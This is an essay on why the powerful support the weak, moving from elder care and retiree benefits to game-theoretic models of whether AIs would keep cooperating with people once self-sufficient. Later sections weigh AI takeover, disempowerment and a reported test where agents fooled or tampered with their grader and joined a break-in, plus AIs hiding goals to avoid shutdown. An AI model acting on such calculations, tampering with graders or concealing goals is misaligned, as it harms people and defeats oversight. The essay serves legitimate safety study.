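Affection explains much of the unpaid care people give. In 1998 an estimated 22.4 million American households, nearly one in four, were caring at home for a relative or friend over fifty, according to government figures that Nussbaum cites. Natural selection readily explains why parents make sacrifices for children who carry their genes. It less readily explains why people nurse a parent who will have no more children, though an attachment formed in childhood may last. Affection does not explain why people pay taxes to support strangers, and it does little for someone with no family or friends.

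Norms do not always favour the weak, but they can make people support relatives they do not love. A son who neglects his mother may lose his neighbours' respect, and in some countries a court may order him to support her. A 1995 law in Singapore lets parents aged sixty or over who cannot support themselves claim maintenance from their children. The norm explains why the son supports his mother, but not why his neighbours care. They may expect to need the same norm when they are old, or they may think neglect is wrong.

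### Care and killing in small societies

In a 1945 book, the American sociologist Leo Simmons collected reports on old age in 71 small-scale societies. People customarily neglected or abandoned the old in 18 of the 39 societies with clear evidence on the point. In the early 1980s, Anthony Glascock and Susan Feinman examined a worldwide sample of non-industrial societies. About half of those with adequate records sometimes killed old people, abandoned them or stopped feeding them.

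Glascock and Feinman also found that many societies distinguished between old people who were still active and those who had become decrepit. The same society might honour the first group and hasten the deaths of the second. We would expect this if support depended on usefulness, and it is the best evidence that the old are not an exception.

But the burden of support may explain it equally well. A frail person needs more food and care than an active one, and a group that moves camp may have to carry him. In the earlier example, Ben would stop supporting Anna if it cost him 15 instead of 10, however useful she had been. The records are also hard to interpret, because ethnographers usually noted a group's custom, not how often people followed it, and some old people asked to die.

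Hunter-gatherer societies could differ sharply in how they treated old people. An Aché man in Paraguay told the anthropologists Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado that he used to kill old women when his people still lived in the forest. The !Kung of the Kalahari normally cared for frail old people, including those without children, according to the anthropologist Harriet Rosenberg. The chain allows for such differences, because workers have a selfish reason to support others only if they expect to be cared for themselves. It does not explain why the !Kung came to expect care and the Aché did not.

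### American retirees

American employers often promised workers both a pension and health insurance in retirement. Retired workers have almost no leverage over a former employer. They cannot strike, and in 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that employers need not bargain with a union over benefits for people who had already retired.

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 protects workers' pensions much better than their health benefits. It prohibits employers from reducing pension benefits that workers have already earned and requires them to set money aside for pensions. A federal agency also insures most traditional pensions. The Act has no similar rule against reducing health benefits, so an employer can cut them unless it has agreed by contract to continue them.

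According to the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation, 66 percent of firms with at least 200 workers that offered health insurance to employees also offered it to retirees in 1988. By 2015, only 23 percent did. Medical costs had risen quickly, and since the early 1990s accounting rules had required companies to report the future cost of these benefits. Many firms cut retiree coverage only for people who had not yet retired, so the fall overstates the number of broken promises.

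Employers also moved away from pensions, and the share of private-sector workers in traditional plans fell from 38 percent in 1980 to 20 percent in 2008. The Act protects the benefits a worker has already earned, but it does not stop employers from closing a plan to new workers or stopping current workers from earning more benefits. People who had already retired were therefore much safer than the workers who came after them.

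*M&G Polymers v. Tackett* (2015) shows how weak the other promise could be. M&G bought a polyester plant in West Virginia in 2000, and its agreement with the union promised certain retirees a "full Company contribution" towards their health care. At the end of 2006 the company told them they would have to pay part of the cost. They sued and won in the lower courts, which presumed that a union bargaining for retirement benefits would want them to last for life. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that presumption. It held that judges should read such contracts like any others, and that obligations normally end when the agreement does. It sent the case back without deciding what this agreement meant.

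Over the same years Congress kept Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programmes for the old, although it raised the pension age and could lawfully have cut much more. The voters who support those programmes expect to grow old themselves, whereas a company's shareholders will not rely on its health plan when they retire. A company may still keep its promises to retirees so that its current workers trust it, but that reason weakens if those workers have not been promised the same benefits.

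### People disabled from birth

An adult who can support himself knows he was not born disabled, so he cannot be insuring himself against that. The philosopher John Rawls asks which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Behind this veil of ignorance, they might well insure against being born disabled, but real taxpayers already know whether they were. Nussbaum also points out that Rawls let the people behind the veil know that their abilities lie within the normal range, and left severe disability for legislators to deal with later.

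Productive people do not know whether their children will be disabled. Silvers and Stein (2007), in *Disability and the Social Contract*, note that even the most productive people work less well if they have to worry about a disabled relative, so they have some reason to agree to support disabled people. The agreement is a form of insurance, but it works only because parents love their children. Silvers and Stein add that the productive members would then write the rules from their own point of view, not that of the people they support.

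The history of American schools fits this account in part. In 1892 Massachusetts's highest court let Cambridge schools exclude a boy with a mental disability because his appearance and behaviour disturbed other children, although it accepted that he was harmless. In 1972 an association founded by parents won disabled children in Pennsylvania the right to a free education, and a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that a shortage of money could not fall more heavily on disabled children than on others. Congress extended the right to the whole country in 1975. The children had no leverage, but their parents could vote and sue. The parents' own interest does not explain why judges and legislators without disabled children agreed, so Nussbaum is probably right that a sense of justice played some part.

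The chain and insurance both need supporters who expect to become weak themselves, or who fear it for someone they love. Votes do not require that expectation, but they help only people who still have some power, and someone with advanced dementia cannot use them. Affection and a sense of justice are the only motives here that require neither an expectation of weakness in the supporter nor power in the person supported. Norms can also restrain a supporter that will never be weak, such as a company or perhaps an AI system, if it needs the good opinion of the people who enforce them. Hume expected the powerless to depend on kindness alone, and the exclusion of children from school before the 1970s shows how little kindness could bring them.

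## How long trade could keep an AI cooperating with people

Frail old people depend on others who no longer need them. People in general could end up in that position if AI systems learn to do everything that people now do for them. Until then, an AI that cared nothing for people might still treat them well, as a king pays a banker he expects to borrow from again. The argument that this would not last runs as follows:

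1. An AI with goals of its own cooperates with people because it needs what they supply.
2. That need will end.
3. Nothing else will make it cooperate.
4. Its cooperation will therefore end too.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't cover every AI. A highly aligned AI, meaning one that itself cares about what people want or need, has another reason to cooperate. The argument also doesn't establish when an AI would stop cooperating, and an AI that stops need not attack anyone. Whether the third premise is true depends on what law, reputation and early guarantees can do. Even if it is true, it matters how long the AI will need people and whether they are safe during that time.

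### What AI still needs people for

AI systems need chips, electricity and repairs, and people still provide all of them. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes the milestone of an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans, and considers it plausible within five to ten years. If a plague killed everyone, such a population would have to keep the power plants running, repair its own machines, and mine quartz and turn it into new chips.

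*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy Lee. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thinks AI will more likely than not reach that point within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

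Lee points out that robot hands lack the touch and precision of human ones, and that robots break down too often. Cotra thinks robots' main weakness is the software that controls them, which is improving. They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable.

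An AI population might still need some people long after it could do without most of them. Cotra can imagine one that needs only thousands of people, doing odd jobs around automated factories. Lee thinks it would need tens of millions, because somebody would have to be at each mine and telephone pole to do the 1 percent of the work that a robot can't.

### Many small gains against one large prize

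In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that trade could keep the peace between people and AIs even when their goals differ. They want the law to let capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that the two sides can trade.

In their model, people and AIs are two players who at first can only ignore each other or attack, meaning try to disempower or destroy the other side for good. If both sides ignore each other, each gets 3,000. A lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. A contract not to fight would not help, because a successful attack would leave no court to punish the attacker. But courts can enforce a small contract, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. Each round of trade brings each side 3,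 and the rounds can be repeated. After 1,667 rounds each side has 5,001, more than a successful attack would bring. A side that expects an attack still does best to attack too, so war remains possible, but both sides gain far more from peace.

This comparison treats a gain in the 1,667th round as worth the same as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only of a very patient AI. The following calculations are not in their article, but they use its payoffs. With a discount factor of *d*, endless trade is worth

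3 / (1 − *d*)

counting the present round. This reaches 5,000 only if *d* is at least 0.9994. At 0.999, all future trade together is worth 3,000, and no number of extra rounds can close the gap.

Suppose instead that the AI does not discount, but that trade has a chance *p* of ending for good after each round. The AI can then expect 3/*p* from trading, so *p* must be below 0.06 percent for trade to keep it cooperating. If the end of trade led to a war that brought each side 1,000, the limit would rise only to 0.075 percent.

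How strict these limits are depends on how much trade fits into a year. The table applies the 0.06 percent limit to an AI that does not discount.

| How often the two sides trade | Years of trade that equal the prize | Highest yearly chance of trade ending |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 4.6 | 20% |
| Once a week | 32 | 3% |
| Once a month | 139 | 0.7% |

If trade ends when the AI becomes self-sufficient, and that is equally likely to happen in any year, Lee's forecast for the next twenty years implies a yearly chance of at most about 0.5 percent, and Cotra's forecast for the next ten implies about 7 percent or more. With weekly trade, the AI would keep the peace under Lee's forecast but attack under Cotra's. With daily trade, it would keep the peace under both. Salib and Goldstein chose their payoffs only for illustration, so we can't use these results to predict whether a real AI would attack,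 but they show that the answer depends on how many years of trade a successful attack would be worth.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a note that cooperation also requires a game with no fixed number of rounds. Yet their appendix contains a three-round game in which both sides cooperate throughout. Each side earns 4 per round of cooperation, or 12 in all, while a lone attacker ends up with a total of 10. Neither side attacks, but only because an attacker loses its earlier gains. If it kept them, attacking in the last round would bring its total to 18. Both sides would then attack in the last round and, by backward induction, in the first. An attacker also loses its earlier gains in the main model, but a real winner would probably keep whatever the war had not destroyed.

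In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib agreed with the host, Filan, that if both sides could foresee a date in the near future when trade would have nothing more to offer, they would probably fight now. A date two million years away might make no difference. Research into how long trade will last could therefore be dangerous, because finding that it will end soon might start the war sooner. Salib still thought it better to know, because people could use the knowledge to shape what happens.

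The end of trade may also become easier to foresee as it approaches. Lee expects ten to twenty years to pass between a good prototype and the hundred million or more robots that could replace human workers, and both sides could see the factories being built. Cotra mentions another route, in which very intelligent AIs direct laboratory work that produces tiny self-copying machines. People would have less warning of that.

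### Comparative advantage

Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to moderately powerful AIs. People can control weaker systems without trading with them, and a strong enough system would neither need people nor fear them. But Salib and Goldstein think the range in between is very wide. An AI might win a war and still end up worse off if the fighting destroyed much of what it wanted. They also argue that trade could remain worthwhile even after AIs become better than people at every task.

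An AI might trade with people because of comparative advantage, the ability to do a job while giving up less than someone else would. For example, a lawyer who charges clients $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, at a cost of $500 in lost fees. An accountant needs a full hour but charges only $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant. An AI that wanted above all to find prime numbers, and was short of chips, might use every chip for that and have people look after its servers in exchange for something it could easily produce, such as a vaccine formula.

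Trade can keep an AI cooperating with people only if people don't use up the resource the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do the work itself, seize the power supply and let people starve.

Filan raised two more difficulties, and Salib accepted both. Explaining a job to a person might take the AI more effort than doing it, and the wage might be too low to live on. If the accountant could not survive on less than $600 for the job, the lawyer would do her own taxes.

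Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a large gain from trade. The lawyer saves $200 by hiring the accountant, but that saving would be little reason not to rob her if robbery would bring in $1 million. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade generally becomes more valuable to an AI as it becomes more capable, because its own time and chips are worth more. But a more capable AI could also do more with whatever it seized, so the gains from seizure may grow as fast as the gains from trade.

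### What people could get by being needed

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks whether a peaceful bargain would leave people as well off as they were before AI. In his model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI's independence is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people's help. An AI with 70 percent independence would lose 30 percent of its output without people, so if it doesn't care about them, it will give up at most 30 percent of the resources to keep their help.

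People may not need much. They had all the resources before AI, but AI may let them do more with less. If people have a share *x* of the resources, and AI has made resources in human hands *s* times as productive, Mohseni's working formula puts their payoff at

1 − *e*⁻ˢˣ

where *e* is about 2.718. Only the product of *s* and *x* matters, so if resources become ten times as productive, people need a tenth of them to be as well off as before. The AI will give up that much only while it is less than 90 percent independent. At 95 percent it would give up at most a twentieth, which would leave people with about 62 percent of their former payoff. Exchange fails sooner if the AI has to hand over more than a tenth just to keep people able to work.

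The AI's capability does not appear in this condition. A more capable AI gains more from people's help, but it also gains more from every resource it keeps, and in the model the two effects cancel out. If that is right, growing capability does not make trade safer for people, and it makes trade less safe if it also makes the AI more independent.

People may also have leverage through the harm they could do. Suppose they could destroy a fifth of what the AI could produce with all the resources. A fully independent AI would then hand over as much as a fifth of the resources to avoid a fight, which is more than the tenth people need. But if the AI's capacity grew tenfold while people's power to do harm stayed the same, they could destroy only 2 percent. In Mohseni's model, people can stay as well off as before only if the share they need is smaller than the sum of the AI's dependence on them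 and the harm they could do.

Even when both sides could gain from a bargain, people may not get enough. If bargaining failed, they could lose land and energy and end up worse off than before AI. An AI with all the bargaining power would give them only enough to match that outcome or to keep them working, whichever was more. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62 percent of them, some division of resources would have left both sides better off than they would be without each other. An AI that cared nothing for people agreed to such a division in only 37 percent. He warns that these shares depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

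*Some economics of artificial superintelligence (2025)* is more hopeful about an AI's self-interest. It argues that a selfish AI that destroyed people would lose what they produce, a key source of wealth. Even an AI that enslaved people might feed, educate and heal them if that increased their output. This gives people a reason to expect to survive while the AI needs them, but not to live well. The paper accepts that the incentive may fail once the AI is self-sufficient.

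### How much an AI would have to care

Once exchange and threats both fail, people stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni measures care as the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to people's payoff rather than its own goal. Let *k* be the AI's capability, meaning how much of its goal it achieves with all the resources. For a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power, his formula for people's payoff implies that the weight must be greater than

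*k* / (*k* + *s*/*e*)

When *s* is 10, this comes to 0.73 for a capability of 10, 0.96 for 100 and 0.996 for 1,000. The more the AI can do with a resource, the more it gives up by leaving that resource to people. The numbers depend on the units, so only the trend is meaningful.

The trend depends on the AI having what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to people. If *s* grows as fast as *k*, the weight in this example stays at 0.73. An AI whose wants could be satisfied would not need near-perfect alignment either.

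AIs that care about people also have to withstand competition from AIs that don't. An AI that leaves people a tenth of its resources has less to grow with than one that leaves them nothing. In Mohseni's model, caring AIs avoid being outcompeted only if selfish AIs expect to lose at least as much through punishment, for instance through an even chance of losing a fifth of their resources. He assumes that AIs spread in proportion to the resources they keep, which may be wrong if developers decide which systems to copy. He counts a developer's decision to retire a selfish system as a punishment.

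*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI (2026)* studies this kind of competition in a separate model and also finds that dependence alone is not enough. Cooperative AIs spread if people reward them by helping them maintain and reproduce themselves. This reward becomes less effective as AIs learn to maintain themselves, or as they become so numerous that people's help is spread too thin.

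### Who keeps the leverage

An AI may depend on people without depending on any particular person. Suppose it can't run without a mineral that two countries can supply. Each country would rather sell cheaply than lose the sale, so they undercut each other until the seller gains almost nothing. Mohseni proves that when several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, each ends up no better off than if bargaining had failed, however badly the AI needs it. To do better, the groups would have to sell jointly, as German merchants had to act together against Bruges.

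This complicates the hope that AI will need millions of workers for a long time. An AI would find it hard to replace Lee's tens of millions of scattered workers, but they would also find it hard to bargain as a group. A small group that controlled chip production could bargain more easily. In one of Mohseni's examples, the AI would cooperate with such a group, 5 percent of the population, without caring about it at all until the AI was 92 percent independent. To cooperate with everyone else, the AI would have to care about them a good deal when it was only half independent, because Mohseni assumes they have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. If they had the small group's advantages, the AI would cooperate with them at that point without caring about them either.

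### Horses and mitochondria

Some very unequal partnerships do last. Mitochondria, which supply energy in most complex cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Mohseni argues that a weaker partner survives because the stronger one either still needs it or controls its reproduction. Most mitochondrial genes have moved into the cell's nucleus, which gives the host cell control over them. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondrion altogether after it acquired another way to do the essential work.

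Horses are closer to the human case because they worked for their keep. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them. They could still pull a plough, so comparative advantage alone did not protect them. Presumably their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Unlike horses, people start out with property, the ability to organise and a part in designing the technology that might replace them, though they may not keep these advantages.

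### What the model assumes

Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will grow more independent, bargain harder and threaten people with larger losses, while the harm people can do shrinks relative to what AI can produce. He does not prove that people will lose their leverage, and he accepts that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI might always need them. The second premise of the argument therefore rests on forecasts such as Cotra's and Lee's, and he models what follows if they come true.

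The end of trade would also not harm people if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs. Mohseni grants this, but he thinks an AI with open-ended goals would want people's land, energy and materials, and could outbid them without fighting. He recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems use still depends on people, as well as how capable the systems are.

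## What could hold an AI to its promises once it no longer needs people

AIs that no longer needed people's work would still need rules among themselves about who owns what. Some writers hope that the same rules would protect people. The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, compares choosing what robots to build with choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has no skills to sell, so he wants low prices and neighbours who won't rob him, and he doesn't need to care much what else they value. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on their savings if robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves. He adds in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings today could support many descendants if property stays secure.

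### Why AIs might not rob people

Guive Assadi works at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion, when they could change the Constitution and would win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would fear being next and stop working and investing. He wants AIs to earn wages and own property so that they would have the same fear. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, he does not assume that AIs will want to hire anyone.

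Even a small risk might be enough to deter AIs from robbing people. Suppose, as an invented example, that each AI owns property worth 100 and would gain 1 if the AIs shared out everything people own. An AI would do better to leave people alone if the robbery raised its own chance of later losing everything by more than about one percentage point. If people owned as much as the AIs, that chance would have to rise by more than 50 points, so on this argument people are safest when their share is small.

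But the robbery might not frighten other AIs. Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, suggests that AIs could distinguish between those who produce something and those who produce nothing, so a productive AI would have no reason to worry. Assadi replies that better AIs will make today's productive ones obsolete, and that an AI which expects to live on its savings will not want a rule that lets others rob the unproductive. Workers support the old for a similar reason, because they will be old themselves. Filan answers that engineers may be able to keep upgrading an AI, since they can inspect and alter it more easily than a brain. Assadi thinks that people might then be upgradable too.

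Other historical cases support Assadi's argument less well than the Alaskan example does. When Congress took the Black Hills from the Sioux, white settlers did not start to doubt their own titles. Assadi himself argues that removing the Cherokee hurt the United States because other tribes then took American offers less seriously, but this distrust spread to people in the same position as the victims. He also compares giving AIs rights to ending slavery, and abolition ended one kind of property while leaving the rest intact.

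*On owning galaxies* makes the same objection about AIs: they may recognise one another's property under a system that does not include people. It adds that a much cleverer AI could get people to sign their property away legally. Fear of being next does not protect against this, because a valid sale alarms nobody. Hanson also grants that newcomers who can vote might overturn the law that protects everyone else.

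Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI gets far ahead of all the others, or if AIs can coordinate so well that they don't need property law. He puts the chance of a runaway in which AI software rapidly improves itself at 5 to 10 percent. His clearest example of one side gaining from total seizure is the British colonisation of Tasmania, where a powerful society suddenly met a very weak one with which it shared no law. He expects people to be safer if many kinds of AI enter the economy gradually.

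### Reputation among AIs

An AI might also keep its promises to people so that other AIs will trust it. Salib, interviewed by Filan, doubts that reputation alone can hold an AI to its promises. Reputation works best in small, close groups whose members deal with one another repeatedly, and he thinks complex economies also need courts that let strangers make commitments.

A good reputation is useful to an AI only if other AIs have to judge it by its past behaviour. If they could read its intentions directly, they would learn nothing new from its betrayal of people. Assadi thinks AIs will still have to rely on past behaviour, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Two AIs could jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but either might hide a back door in it.

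Even without such insight, other AIs might conclude only that the traitor abandons partners it no longer needs. That would worry an AI that expected to become obsolete, so reputation relies on much the same fear as property law does. Reputation would do little to restrain an AI that needed neither people nor other AIs.

### Costly to fight, cheap to keep

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that most AIs with goals of their own would do better to trade than to fight. His example is an AI that wants only paperclips. If it is about as capable as a person, it would risk imprisonment or deactivation by stealing them, but it could buy or make them legally if it were allowed to own property. Barnett draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who explained wars between rational parties as failures of bargaining. Because war is wasteful,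 some settlement should leave both sides better off than fighting would.

A commenter on the essay replies that the settlement may amount to extortion. Suppose an AI could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40 percent chance of being caught. People would gladly pay it not to, but it could demand far more five minutes later. An AI may also be unable to make the threat openly but still able to release the disease in secret, in which case there is nothing to negotiate. Under bargaining theory, people therefore have some reason to hope for peace, but the terms may be bad for them.

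In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett describes a future in which people receive less than 1 percent of the world's income but live well. He considers this acceptable and more or less the default outcome.

An AI indifferent to people would have no reason to spare them, even if doing so took very little of its resources. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, against the hope that AIs will leave people alone because the solar system has plenty of room. For an AI that captured all the Sun's output, leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up about 0.000000045 percent of that energy. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who would like it, because he would have to want to. An AI that cared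 about people even slightly could easily give up that much sunlight to spare them.

Yudkowsky's calculation also describes a late stage. When AIs first become self-sufficient, their factories and power plants will presumably be on Earth, where people occupy much of the useful land. Sparing people will then mean giving up a lot of resources, though people may still be able to do enough damage to make a war unattractive. Later, sparing them may take few resources, and they may be harmless. The worst time would be any period in between when people could no longer do serious damage but still held resources that AIs badly wanted.

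### Guarantees people could build now

People may never again have as much to bargain with as they do today. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that people own the chips, capital and factories, and that the first highly capable AIs will still struggle with physical work. An AI that tried to build its own economy in the desert would grow more slowly than one that leased what it needed from people. Patel wants to use this period to bring AIs into the existing system of law and taxes.

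He compares the result to American workers' support for old people. He estimates that roughly 20 percent of a six-figure income goes to old people, and says workers pay because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse. They might leave if the rate were 99 percent. But workers pay because the state can force them to, and old people help choose its government. The arrangement would protect people from AIs only as long as people, or someone who cared about them, controlled the state.

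Another possible guarantee is to keep AIs dependent on people for repairs. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* models AI systems as belonging to lineages whose members share a design, and a fault or a power failure can hit a whole lineage at once. Helping people uses resources that a system could have used to multiply, but people are more likely to restore systems that helped them after a failure. A helpful lineage therefore grows more slowly when nothing goes wrong but recovers better from failures. Natural selection can favour helpful lineages even though no AI in the model reasons about promises.

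Let *p* be the chance of a failure in each generation of AI, and *c* the fraction of its resources that a system gives up by helping. People restore a helpful system with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they reward help. Let *a* be the lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to restore it. If people offer no reward except repairs, selection favours helping in this share of cases:

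*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *a*) / (2*s* − 1)

If the result is negative, the share is zero. The table applies the formula to a failure chance of 2 percent and a cost of 10 percent.

| Accuracy of people's rewards | No self-repair | Self-repair at 10% of people's capacity | Self-repair at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

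Even in the best case here, AIs help people only a fifth of the time, and they stop long before they can repair themselves as well as people can. The change can also be abrupt. If a lineage can spend resources either on helping people or on improving its own repairs, selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same resources, so help stops altogether once self-repair gives more.

People may also fail to keep their side of the bargain. Checking which AIs have been helpful takes effort, and everyone benefits when somebody does it, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. Harsher penalties for selfish systems are not a simple solution, because they can favour systems that only look helpful or that evade the checks.

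A firmer protection in the model is AIs' inability to repair themselves. Without any self-repair, they cannot drive the human population to zero, because their own numbers collapse as people become too few to restore them. With self-repair, chance can decide the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures struck, AIs became helpful enough to sustain human growth within ten human generations in 52 percent of runs. These figures depend on the assumption that whatever AIs do for themselves harms people, but the case for keeping AIs dependent on people for some essential repairs does not depend on the exact numbers.

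### An AI that cares about people

An aligned AI would need none of these incentives. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that developers can build one by improving present methods. They are replying to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that training gives an AI preferences that are "practically impossible to predict". Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people a hard-to-predict liking for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could shape the brain only through genes, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They expect an AI's values to follow its training much as people's values follow their upbringing.

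The two sides also disagree about what an AI's good behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to friendly behaviour, since developers train models until they act that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could also suspect a coworker who brings cookies to the office of wanting to poison everyone. They find both suspicions implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

The comparison with a colleague leaves out that every AI so far has worked where people could retrain it or switch it off. As in the early rounds of the game that Kreps and colleagues studied, good conduct now is weak evidence of how an AI would behave once it needed no one. Having language models play a game with an announced last round would not solve the problem, because the models would still depend on people for everything outside the game and might only be imitating human players they had read about.

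Bad conduct under human control is easier to interpret than good conduct. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* describes a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither training nor dependence on people had made these agents reliable. Because they still needed people, they are not an example of a promise lapsing once that need ends.

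Barnett and colleagues expect developers to correct such faults as they appear. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the methods must work the first time an AI is strong enough to win, when nobody can correct a mistake. Barnett and colleagues see a long middle range in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over the world. If AIs stopped needing people only gradually, people would get more such warnings, provided that some of the AIs that broke their word did so too early to succeed. Assadi adds that paying AIs wages would give companies a commercial reason to align them, since an AI would repay its training costs only if it wanted to.

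### Governments and owners who stop needing people

Even if an obedient AI does no harm on its own initiative, it might free its owner from needing anyone else. *On owning galaxies* describes a chief executive whose AI is loyal to him personally, and suggests that he would be unlikely to resign just because the board had a legal right to remove him.

The blogger Scott Alexander, replying below the essay, thinks such a coup would be hard to carry out. The executive would have to replace his safety staff with people who were both loyal and very competent, then retrain every important model over several months without anyone alerting the government. The protection is that the executive needs employees, who might refuse. Alexander considers whether the executive could wait until AIs do most of the work, but thinks this requires implausible assumptions about who has access to what. Another commenter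 asks whether a whole company might seize power over the rest of the world, even if its chief executive could not seize power over the company.

A reader replying to Patel argues that citizens have kept their political power because governments have depended on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Labour has earned a large share of national income for more than a century, so governments have needed workers' support. The reader can think of few groups, if any, that lost all their economic power and kept their political power, and offers the European aristocracy as a comparison. The reader also points to two 2025 works on this danger, *Gradual Disempowerment* by Jan Kulveit and colleagues and *The Intelligence Curse* by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. The second title alludes to the resource curse, the idea that governments funded by oil have less reason to look after their people.

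Charles II set a small-scale precedent when he stopped calling Parliament because his existing taxes brought in enough money. A government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies would need to keep those companies running but might not need its citizens' consent.

Patel answers that people would own shares in the growing economy and that the state could tax AIs on people's behalf. But dividends and benefits are themselves promises that the state would have to enforce. Governments support retired and disabled people, but those governments still answer to people who work and expect to grow old.

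Alexander expects developers to keep telling AIs to obey national law and to defer to a board that would eventually include the government. Such instructions could become a lasting guarantee if they also required AIs to refuse unlawful orders from their owners and officials. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and rulers have had to take that into account. Machines would restrain a ruler in the same way only if someone built them to refuse and the ruler could not change their instructions.

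### Promises to AI models

People have also begun to make promises to AIs, with the AI as the weaker party. Anthropic, for example, has pledged to preserve its retired models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. A retired model earns the company nothing and cannot legally enforce the pledge. Salib told Filan that an AI has no recourse today if people break an agreement with it, and that any money in a model's digital wallet would belong to the developer.

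Storing old models is cheap, so Anthropic gives up little by keeping its promise to do so. A promise to keep running an old model, or to set aside money for its goals, would be harder to honor, especially if another company bought the developer. Barnett argues that AIs that expect people to shut them down or modify them have a reason to hide what they want. Later models can read how developers treated earlier ones, and may judge new offers by that record. Keeping a promise to a model that is no longer useful to its developer would be better evidence of good faith than keeping one to a model still in use.
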